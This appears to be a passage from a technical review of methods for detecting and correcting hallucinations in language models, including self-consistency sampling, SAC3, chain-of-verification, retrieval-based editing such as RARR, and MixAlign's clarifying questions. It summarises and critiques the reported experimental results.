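In their results for the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

Reasoning may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with their reasoning mode on and off and collected almost 75,000 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence didn't beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 tested combinations of method, dataset and model.

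Long answers have a related problem, because a model generates later text from any false claim it has already written. If it gives a scientist the wrong university, it may go on to invent a supervisor there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that false claims directly following another false claim were nearly four times as common as the first in a run, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. Chakrabarti expects SelfCheckGPT to share this weakness but tested only semantic entropy. SelfCheckGPT might be less affected, since each of its samples starts again from the question and may not contain the first false claim.

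### Rephrasing the question and asking a second model

If a model gives the same false answer in every sample, one way to check it is to reword the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, asked ChatGPT whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but ChatGPT answered no every time, usually adding that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13. When they asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, ChatGPT answered yes.

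SAC3 has the model write ten rephrased questions, discards any that change the meaning, and collects an answer to each remaining question. It then calculates the share of these question-and-answer pairs that disagree with the original pair. It compares whole pairs because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Can you divide 3691 by another number?" SAC3 can also ask a second model the questions and add that model's disagreement to the score.

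| AUROC | Same question, ten samples | Rephrased questions | Rephrased questions and second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 | |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 | |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.772 |

The nearly perfect scores are weak evidence of how the method performs on ordinary questions. Every number in the first set is prime, and the researchers wrote the false answers themselves, so a model that answered "yes" to any rephrased question would also have scored perfectly. The senator questions have the same flaw, since the right answer is always "no". HotpotQA and Natural Questions provide better evidence, and rephrasing raised AUROC by about 0.07 on them.

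In the GPT-3.5 experiments by Watson and colleagues, however, varying the wording barely helped the model reach right answers and mostly turned right answers into wrong ones. SAC3 could still catch an error when a new wording produced a different wrong answer, but it would also flag some right answers.

A second model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But models from different companies do share some mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three Claude models.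 Each model repeated these shared errors in most of its samples.

The second model also has to be able to answer the questions. In a version of the senator test that contained only false answers, rephrasing alone caught 97.0% of them. Adding a small second model lowered this to 85.6%, because that model refused to answer many of the questions.

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes FINCH-ZK, a system that combines both ideas. It draws samples from several models with differently worded prompts. A judge model then compares each sentence of the answer with each sample and marks it as accurate, neutral or contradicted. On 847 questions and answers with human labels, FINCH-ZK's F1 score for individual sentences was 49.2%, compared with 46.8% for SelfCheckGPT. For whole answers, the scores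 were 65.1% and 62.0%. The choice of judge mattered much more than the extra models. Switching to Llama 4 Scout as the judge raised FINCH-ZK's score for whole answers to 76.3%, while drawing all the samples from one model lowered it only to 62.0%.

FINCH-ZK also corrects the sentences it flags. A model rewrites each one using the judge's explanation of the error, then revises the whole answer using the samples. On 198 graduate-level science questions, this raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%, a gain of eight questions. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 76.8%, but a version of SelfCheckGPT adapted to make corrections raised it to 75.8%, only two fewer correct answers.

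The paper also reports that the share of fully accurate Llama responses rose from 42.9% to 90.9%. That is hard to believe, since the model chose the right option on only 76.8% of the questions. Either the judge model accepted many responses with a wrong final answer, or the automatic matching of answer choices missed many correct answers.

### Detection results from 2026

Repeated sampling has scored lower in recent tests than in the original papers. In *HalluScan* (2026), agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.638 over 600 responses, while asking the model to rate its own confidence scored 0.688. For some small models, semantic entropy was higher for correct answers than for hallucinations, the opposite of what the method assumes. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.595 and methods modeled on SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579. The paper's own detector, which combines 31 signals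 including semantic entropy, reached 0.825 in its best run. These results show that it isn't safe to expect 0.79 in a new application, though they don't show that the methods have become worse, because AUROC depends heavily on the questions and the model.

Sampling may also be unnecessary when token probabilities are available. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) calculated a score from the model's uncertainty at each token of a single answer. Across eight question sets and ten models, including GPT-4.1, they found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that need several samples. But some newer systems don't reveal enough to calculate such a score. In the tests for *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate token at each position, which is too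 few to calculate an entropy. Repeated sampling still works with these models because it needs only the text.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, compared detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Small classifiers that read a model's internal activity beat both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in every language. However, the classifiers were trained on labeled examples, which the sampling methods don't need, and a user who can reach a model only through a company's website can't run them.

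### From a flagged sentence to a better answer

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence in an answer but doesn't change the answer. Using those scores to reduce hallucination requires a threshold and a rule for whether to delete the sentences above it, regenerate them, or abstain. Any comparison with CPR or MPR, which do change the answer, depends on that rule.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, 200 of them false. A detector catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 15% of the true ones.

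| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 680 | 720 |

Deleting every flagged sentence leaves 720 sentences, 40 of them false. This cuts the share of false sentences from 20% to 5.6%, but it also removes 120 true sentences. These may well be the most useful ones, since specific details vary more between samples than generalities do.

**Regenerating** the flagged sentences keeps the text at full length, but the result depends on how many of the replacements are false. If 20% are, as in the original text, they add 56 false sentences to the 40 that the detector missed, for a total of 96 in 1,000. But the flagged sentences cover the points on which the model was least consistent, so the replacements will probably be false more often than that. If half are false, the total is 180, only slightly below the original 200. Above 57%, regeneration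 increases the number of false sentences. Checking the new sentences would help, but the check would still miss falsehoods that the model repeats.

**Abstaining** suits short answers. Farquhar and colleagues had the system refuse the questions with the highest semantic entropy, which improved accuracy on the rest. Abstaining works badly for long text if one flagged sentence is enough to withhold the whole answer. If 28% of sentences were flagged at random, only about 4% of ten-sentence answers would have no flags. Real errors tend to cluster, so more answers would pass, but judging a long answer by its average score would still work better.

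All of these rules become less useful as models make fewer errors. If only 50 of the 1,000 sentences were false, the same detector would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag about 143 true ones, so nearly four out of five deleted sentences would be true. A higher threshold would spare more true sentences but miss more false ones. This problem couldn't show up in the original SelfCheckGPT experiment, because nearly three quarters of its sentences contained errors.

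## How does chain-of-verification work?

Chain-of-verification (CoVe) rewrites the answer after checking it, whereas SelfCheckGPT only flags doubtful sentences. The model drafts a reply, writes questions that test the facts in it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In the original version, one model does all of this without consulting outside sources. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) found in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* that the method removed far more false statements than true ones, although on one test it removed over a third of the true ones.

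### One list question in four steps

The paper's main example is a request to name some politicians who were born in New York City.

1. **Draft.** The model answers as usual. Its list includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. **Plan.** The model receives the request and the draft, and writes questions that test the draft's facts, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. **Answer.** The model answers each question. It places Clinton's birth in Chicago, Trump's in Queens, which is part of New York City, and Bloomberg's in Boston.
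4. **Revise.** The model receives the draft together with the questions and answers, and writes a new list. Clinton and Bloomberg are gone, and the list now starts with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The prompt for each step contains a few worked examples of that step. In the paper's templates, the prompt for the last step introduces the verification answers with the words "From another source", although the same model wrote them.

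The check covers only what the questions ask about. If the plan had skipped Bloomberg, he would probably have stayed on the list.

### Hiding the draft

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four variants, which differ mainly in what the model can read while it answers the verification questions.

| Variant | How the model answers the questions | What it can read meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Writes the questions and answers in one pass | The draft and all earlier answers |
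| Two-step | Answers all the questions in a new prompt | The questions and its earlier answers |
| Factored | Answers each question in its own prompt | Only that question |
| Factor-and-revise | As in factored, then compares each draft fact with its verification answer in a further prompt | Only that question, until the comparison |

If the model can see a draft that lists Bloomberg among politicians born in New York, it is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where he was born. Hiding the draft removes this influence.

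The model can still repeat an error if the verification question contains it. ChatGPT correctly gave Fumio Kishida's date of birth as July 29, 1957, but said yes when asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957. CoVe therefore uses open questions where it can. On one of the list tests described below, 22% of the items in the final answers were correct with open questions, compared with 19% with yes/no questions.

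Hiding the draft also has a drawback, because each verification question has to make sense on its own. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which CoVe checks the answer to a word problem about a cake that costs 6 euros. One verification question was whether the cost of the cake was confirmed to be 6 euros. Without the text of the problem, the model replied that it couldn't tell. That check was useless, though the final answer was still right.

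### Results on lists, short answers and biographies

The experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, and compared its first drafts with its revised answers. The easier list test had 56 questions, each asking for people of a given profession born in a given city. The researchers checked the names against the database Wikidata to measure precision, the share of listed names that are correct.

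| Version | Correct names per answer | False names per answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Across all 56 questions, the drafts contained about 33 correct names and 165 false ones. Two-step CoVe left about 21 correct and 38 false, removing 77% of the false names and 36% of the correct ones. The paper describes the loss of correct names as relatively small. But with only about 21 correct names left, at least 35 of the 56 final answers contained none, compared with at least 23 of the drafts.

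A harder test used 55 questions made from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. Factored CoVe raised precision from 12% to 22%. The table suggests that almost no correct items were lost, but its counts for the two-step and factored variants don't match the stated precision. For example, the two-step counts imply a precision of 49%, but the table gives 21%.

CoVe can also add correct answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked the model 418 questions that each had several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year, and supplied no documents. Factored CoVe raised precision from 40% to 50% and recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, from 38% to 46%.

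The third kind of test asked for biographies. FActScore is the percentage of facts in a biography that an automatic checker finds support for. The last two columns multiply this score by the average number of facts, so they are approximate.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
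| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor-and-revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about 5% of the supported ones, while plain factored CoVe removed about 20% of the supported ones. The separate comparison step seems to matter most for keeping true statements. With this step, Llama 65B scored higher than ChatGPT (58.7) and the search-based system PerplexityAI (61.6), though PerplexityAI remained better on very rare facts.

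### Can a model verify what it doesn't know?

One objection to chain-of-verification is that the same model writes the draft and checks it. If the model wrongly learned in training that Bloomberg was born in New York, it will give the same answer to the verification question, whether or not the draft is in its prompt.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, put a version of this into mathematical terms. They consider facts that nobody could infer from a general pattern, such as a particular person's birthday. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question, $M$ the trained model and $Y$ the answer it gives after any amount of further processing. If $I$ measures how much information one thing carries about another, then

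$$I(A;Y) \le I(A;M)$$

The same model drafts, checks and revises the answer, so these steps can't add information about the birthday that the model doesn't already contain.

This limits what CoVe can achieve but doesn't rule it out, because the limit depends on everything stored in the model, and a first draft may use much less than that. Whether CoVe can work depends on how often a model gets a fact wrong in the draft despite having it stored, and on whether it can tell a better second answer from a worse one.

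### When self-correction makes answers worse

Early experiments on the second point were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again. The table gives accuracy before and after two rounds of review.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 41.8% |
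| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 83.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 36.5% |

Every score fell, although most models answered only 200 questions per test and some of the drops are small enough to be due to chance. Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the known correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which protects every answer that is already right and gives the model extra guesses at the rest. GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose to 89.7% under those conditions.

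Huang and colleagues also found a case where a better prompt made checking harmful. In a writing task with set constraints, an earlier paper had put important instructions only in the feedback prompt, and self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues moved the instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. If an answer is bad because the prompt left something out, fixing the prompt works better than correcting the answer afterwards.

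These results apply only partly to CoVe. The models' drafts stayed in context throughout, as in joint CoVe, and most of the questions tested reasoning. Some prompts told the model to find problems with its answer, which may have encouraged needless changes.

Newer models do better, especially when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on several tasks in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). In SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, which are hard to find but easy to check. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions, and the ones used here were multiple-choice. All figures are percentages of all questions.

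| Test and model | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points overall but dropped more than three quarters of its initially correct answers. Many of those were probably lucky guesses, and the model made new lucky guesses in the second round.

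Tie and colleagues tested CoVe itself. Averaged over several models, it raised accuracy by 5.8 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on HotpotQA, but lowered it by 1.4 on CommonsenseQA. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 37.4%. The GPQA baseline is suspiciously low, because the test normally offers four options and random guessing would score 25%. Some of the improvement may come from answers that a program could read only after the second attempt.

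They also measured both kinds of change for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult tests. CoVe corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. These rates imply a break-even point. If a model's accuracy is $a$, the share of wrong answers that it corrects is $c$ and the share of right answers that it spoils is $s$, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,s$$

CoVe raises accuracy only if $a < c/(c+s)$, a threshold of about 84% here. At an accuracy of 60%, CoVe would raise it by about 12 points, and at 95% it would lower it by about 5. The rates vary between models, but the formula shows why the same procedure can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Stronger models may also correct a smaller share of their mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate because stronger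 models make deeper errors.

### Why short questions can be easier

Supporters of CoVe argue that verification questions are easier than the original task. In the Wikidata experiment, about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

The two figures measure different things, so the gap overstates the model's ability to check itself. Still, a wrong verification answer can correctly remove a name. If the model wrongly says that Hillary Clinton was born in Boston, she still comes off the New York list. Wrong answers do more harm when they remove correct names, and an error rate of 30% is roughly in line with the 36% of correct names that two-step CoVe removed.

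*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation for the gap. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. It "knows" the fact only if it can also answer four differently worded questions, two of them reversed. For example, if the source says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reverse question would be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

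GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning first, could not recall 25% to 33%. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, though models recognized the right answer to both equally well when given multiple choices. A request for politicians born in New York probably works like a reverse question, since biographies usually name the person before the birthplace, while "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" follows the usual order.

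This is good evidence that models have often learned facts that they get wrong in their drafts. However, the evidence comes from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in training. A short question is much less likely to produce a correct answer when the fact appears only once in the training text, or never.

### Verification with retrieved documents

For those facts, the verification step needs outside evidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested adding retrieval. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes a version for engineering work called CoVe-RAG+. It retrieves documents such as technical standards and drafts an answer from them. It then writes a verification question for each claim, answers it from the documents and computes a confidence score. If the score is too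 low, it searches again and repeats the check. In the final answer, it flags any claim it could not verify.

The design makes sense, but the reported results aren't usable evidence. The paper gives FActScores of 55.9 for CoVe, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combination. The same three numbers appear in the biography results of the original CoVe paper, where they are the scores for the unverified draft, joint CoVe and factor-and-revise, respectively.

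*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence that background knowledge helps. In this method, the model writes a plan for checking an answer, follows it step by step, and decides whether the answer contains a hallucination. If it finds one, it uses its analysis to revise the answer. When GPT-3.5 checked question-answer pairs, supplying background knowledge raised its accuracy at detecting hallucinations from 66.5% to 82.3% and its F1 score from 67.8% to 80.4%.

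Without that knowledge, HalluClean raises many false alarms. With DeepSeek-V3 as the checker, its accuracy on question answering was 70.5% and its F1 score was 71.5%. If half of the test answers contained hallucinations, these scores imply that it flagged 74% of the hallucinated answers and 33% of the sound ones. Unlike factored CoVe, HalluClean has access to the answer throughout the check, but the experiment does not show whether this caused the false alarms.

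The paper also reports that revision reduced hallucinations in question answering by 74.0%, exactly the share of hallucinated answers that the checker must have flagged. The figures for dialogue and summarization also match. Either the model that re-examined the revised answers passed all of them, or the reduction rate is just the share of hallucinated answers flagged. Under a stricter measure, which required a revision to closely resemble the reference answer, the reduction was 64.5%. Neither figure includes the sound answers that the system rewrote.

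### Do reasoning models already do this?

Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write out long reasoning before they answer, and much of it looks like verification. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that, on mathematics problems, steps that check or reconsider earlier work often made up about a third or more of the total. If those steps already do what CoVe does, adding a separate verification loop should help little.

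In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did on mathematics problems after reaching a first answer. More than 90% of the later passes over a problem confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra text took up between 17% and 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

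Models can correct some mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that every model recovered from some of them, although all except DeepSeek-R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. A planted error may be easier to notice than one the model produced itself.

For factual questions, reasoning shares a weakness with joint CoVe, because the model writes each check with its earlier statements in its context. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps models recall even simple facts, partly because the models first generate related facts. When those related facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false.

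More reasoning doesn't reliably solve this. Zhao, Hooi and Ng varied how long 14 models reasoned about factual questions and found that hallucinations didn't consistently fall for most of them. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, and 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions on which it had previously abstained. In one case, the model's reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to expressing fair confidence in the year, which was wrong, and included made-up supporting details.

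Adding a loop outside the model's reasoning has brought small gains so far. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.2 points on HLE in tests by Stav and colleagues, perhaps because it had already corrected itself while reasoning. Tie and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models benefit little, but they rely mainly on DeepSeek-V3, which most people would not class as a reasoning model. QwQ, which they also tested, improved on most tasks.

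Models may have more room to improve on facts than on mathematics. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its score by just over one point on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction didn't help on mathematics, where the model presumably reasoned well already. A factored check, which hides the reasoning as well as the draft, could in principle catch errors that a long chain of reasoning has reinforced, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

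Another approach is to train models to check their answers while reasoning, so that they need no separate verification loop. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) does this by training on examples of factual verification. The trained models gave fewer wrong answers and lost few correct ones, while the comparison methods, including self-consistency, reduced errors mostly by abstaining.

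## What does retrieval-based alignment do, and does it act before or after the answer?

Retrieved documents can supply facts that a model never learned, but the model still has to identify which part of them answers the question, which is hard when the user's wording doesn't match the data. MixAlign matches the conditions in a question to rows in a table and generates a clarifying question for the user when it can't find a confident match. This happens before the model answers, so MixAlign is a form of prompt refinement, although the MPR paper lists it as a post-hoc method.

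### The "America Open" example

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced MixAlign in *The Knowledge Alignment Problem*. In their main example, a user asks "Which sport has event called America Open?" and the system has retrieved these rows:

| City | Event | Year | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | U.S. Open | 2023 | Tennis |
| Paris | French Open | 2023 | Tennis |
| Los Angeles | U.S. Open | 2023 | Golf |

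The user means the golf tournament, but no row mentions an "America Open", and two rows could fit. Without help, a model may assume New York and answer "tennis", even though the right row is in its prompt.

MixAlign starts with explicit alignment, which handles the conditions that the question states.

1. **Extract.** The model receives the column names and looks for a matching phrase in the question. It finds "America Open" for the event and nothing for the city or year.
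2. **Match.** The model chooses the event that "America Open" refers to, or replies "None" if it is unsure.
3. **Ask.** After a "None", the model writes a question for the user: "Is the event you are referring to U.S. Open?" The user says yes.

Implicit alignment then handles the conditions that the question leaves out.

4. **Filter.** The model removes the Paris row, which leaves two.
5. **Choose a column.** The model looks for a column that separates the remaining rows and that the user can probably answer. The year is the same in both, so it picks the city.
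6. **Ask.** The model asks which city hosted the event, and the user replies "L.A."

The model now receives the question, the rows and both clarifications, and answers "golf". The first question to the user would have been unnecessary if step 2 had found a confident match, and the second if only one row had remained after step 4.

### Why MixAlign is not a post-hoc method

Zhang and colleagues describe the change to the prompt as

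$$\text{LLM}(A \mid Q, K) \rightarrow \text{LLM}(A \mid Q, K, C)$$

where $Q$ is the question, $K$ the retrieved rows, $C$ the clarifications and $A$ the answer. The symbols to the right of the bar are what the model reads before it answers. MixAlign adds $C$ to them and never uses a draft of $A$.

In the same notation, the last step of chain-of-verification (CoVe) would be $\text{LLM}(A' \mid Q, A, V)$, where $A$ is the draft, $V$ the results of the verification questions and $A'$ the revised answer. This step can't run until a draft exists. Shim and colleagues group MixAlign with CoVe and SelfCheckGPT as post-hoc methods, perhaps because it acts after retrieval, but it doesn't act after the answer.

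### The test with a simulated user

Zhang and colleagues tested MixAlign on 1,173 questions whose answers are in tables. The people who wrote the original questions had seen the tables, so GPT-4 removed conditions such as time and place to imitate a user who hadn't. Each prompt included the right row and a varying number of irrelevant ones. The test therefore measures how well a model uses retrieved data, not how well a system finds it. An old GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, answered the questions. GPT-4 played the user and judged the answers.

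The table shows MixAlign's advantage in percentage points over two simpler ways of asking the user for clarification. The ranges cover different numbers of irrelevant rows.

| Compared with | Answers that include the correct one | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Asking without the retrieved rows | 8.1 to 11.7 more | 9.0 to 11.8 fewer |
| Asking with the retrieved rows | 4.6 to 8.9 more | 6.3 to 9.2 fewer |

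The simpler methods often just repeated the user's question. By the paper's criteria, 36% of their questions were usable when written without the rows and 28% when written with them, compared with all of MixAlign's.

The larger improvements in the abstract, of up to 22.2% and 27.1%, come from a run in which GPT-4 wrote ideal clarifications using the correct row and answer, not from MixAlign. With MixAlign, about 29% of answers still contained a hallucination, judging by the paper's breakdown of results.

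Much of the benefit came from the user's help. When the researchers removed the user and relied on the model's own matching, performance fell sharply, and fell further as they added irrelevant rows. MixAlign answered only 14% to 22% of questions without the user's help. For the rest, it asked the user an average of 1.08 to 1.19 questions.

The simulated user was also unusually well informed, because it could read the details of the correct row. For example, one question was where a player of the card game Magic: The Gathering had won, and MixAlign's clarifying question was in which season. GPT-4, as the simulated user, could look up the season, but a fan who doesn't know where the player won may not know when either. The gains would probably be smaller with real users.

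MixAlign needed 3.7 model calls per question on average and added 4.87 seconds of delay, excluding the time a person would take to read and reply.

### Retrieval that edits a finished answer

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses retrieval "after generation rather than before". In one example, a draft states that the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. A model writes questions about the draft's facts, such as how often the nostrils switch, and the system searches the web for each one. It finds an article that gives the interval as about two hours. A model then checks whether the article and the draft disagree. Since they do, it changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest unchanged.

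Human judges measured how many sentences the retrieved evidence fully supported, and whether the edited text kept its original intent.

| Type of text | Supported before | Supported after | Kept its intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Dialogue | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

More than half of the sentences still lacked full support, partly because RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. An older editor, EFEC, raised support on the factual answers to 48.3%, but only 16% of its edits kept the original intent. EFEC often cut a whole passage down to one sentence, which leaves fewer unsupported claims.

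Correcting an answer after it is written can also make it inconsistent. According to one draft, Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion. Misleading evidence caused other errors, as when RARR changed the original network of a 1980s police drama from NBC to MeTV, which shows the reruns.

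*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) presents MECV, a newer system that corrects news summaries. For each claim, MECV collects evidence from the source article, Wikipedia and a web search. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If their average rating is above 0.5, a third model rewrites only the incorrect words.

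Xie and Ni tested MECV on 100 summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error. MECV left the 43 accurate summaries unchanged but missed most of the errors. The average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 overall, and from 67 to 69 on the summaries with errors. A separate classifier's contradiction score for the summaries with errors fell only from 72 to 69, while accurate summaries scored 2. This is roughly the drop one would expect if MECV had fixed two or three of the 57 errors. MECV took about a minute per summary.

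The paper's human ratings are hard to reconcile with so few edits. Three people rated 50 summaries before and after correction, and average reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. An unchanged summary should get about the same rating both times. Even if every edited summary went from the lowest possible rating to the highest, it would take nearly five of the 50 to produce this rise. The paper also reports a 22-point lead for MECV over RARR, but RARR's score of 60 comes from another study. Uncorrected summaries scored 81 in Xie and Ni's test, so the MECV and RARR scores probably aren't comparable.

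Like other checkers, both systems can pass a draft that is accurate but about the wrong subject, such as the wrong meaning of "GAM".

### Asking only when the question is ambiguous

A clarifying question can prevent this kind of error without any retrieval. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) tested this in *CLAM*, where a model first judges whether a question is ambiguous. If it is, the model asks the user for the missing detail, then answers with the whole exchange in its prompt. Otherwise, it answers straight away.

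The test used 200 clear trivia questions and an ambiguous version of each. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A language model that could see the clear version played the user. In the last column, a correct answer earns only 0.8 points if the model asked a needless question first.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
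| Answer directly | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Instruct the model to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Always ask | 53.5% | 48.3% |
| CLAM | 54.8% | 54.4% |

Asking the user questions produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Asking selectively added only about one point, and its main benefit is sparing the user pointless questions. The models were versions of GPT-3. A missing name is much easier to notice than a term like "GAM", which makes sense as written.

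### Do current models ask when they should?

Language models usually don't ask for missing information. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on real queries to a commercial assistant. The models asked a follow-up question on fewer than 11% of the queries that lacked important information, and larger models were not clearly better. The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter model by rewarding questions that recovered missing details. After training, it asked about more than 88% of vague queries without asking too often about complete ones.

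The problem is only partly a failure to notice ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions. When asked whether the questions were ambiguous, most models identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of them. But many models also labeled clear questions as ambiguous, so a system that acted on every such label would ask many needless questions.

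Adding retrieved passages made the models ask even fewer clarifying questions, perhaps because the passages made the original question look answerable. MixAlign avoids this by using retrieved data to identify what to ask.

Asking more questions doesn't guarantee better results, either. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested AI agents on long tasks. GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Yet GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that asking did harm. The benchmark in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) requires agents to clarify a request while searching. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 57.0% of the benchmark's intermediate checkpoints but reached the right final answer only 39.8% of the time. The best model did so 43.1% of the time.

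### Should a system ask about "GAM" or guess?

A wrong guess can go unnoticed because the resulting answer may be well sourced. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave both versions to agents that search the web and write reports. With all the important details gone, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification only 13% to 18% of the time. On one set of questions, its score for meeting the user's original need fell from 0.61 to 0.22. But on the two sets where they measured it, the share of its citations that supported its claims fell only from 70.9% to 68.8%.

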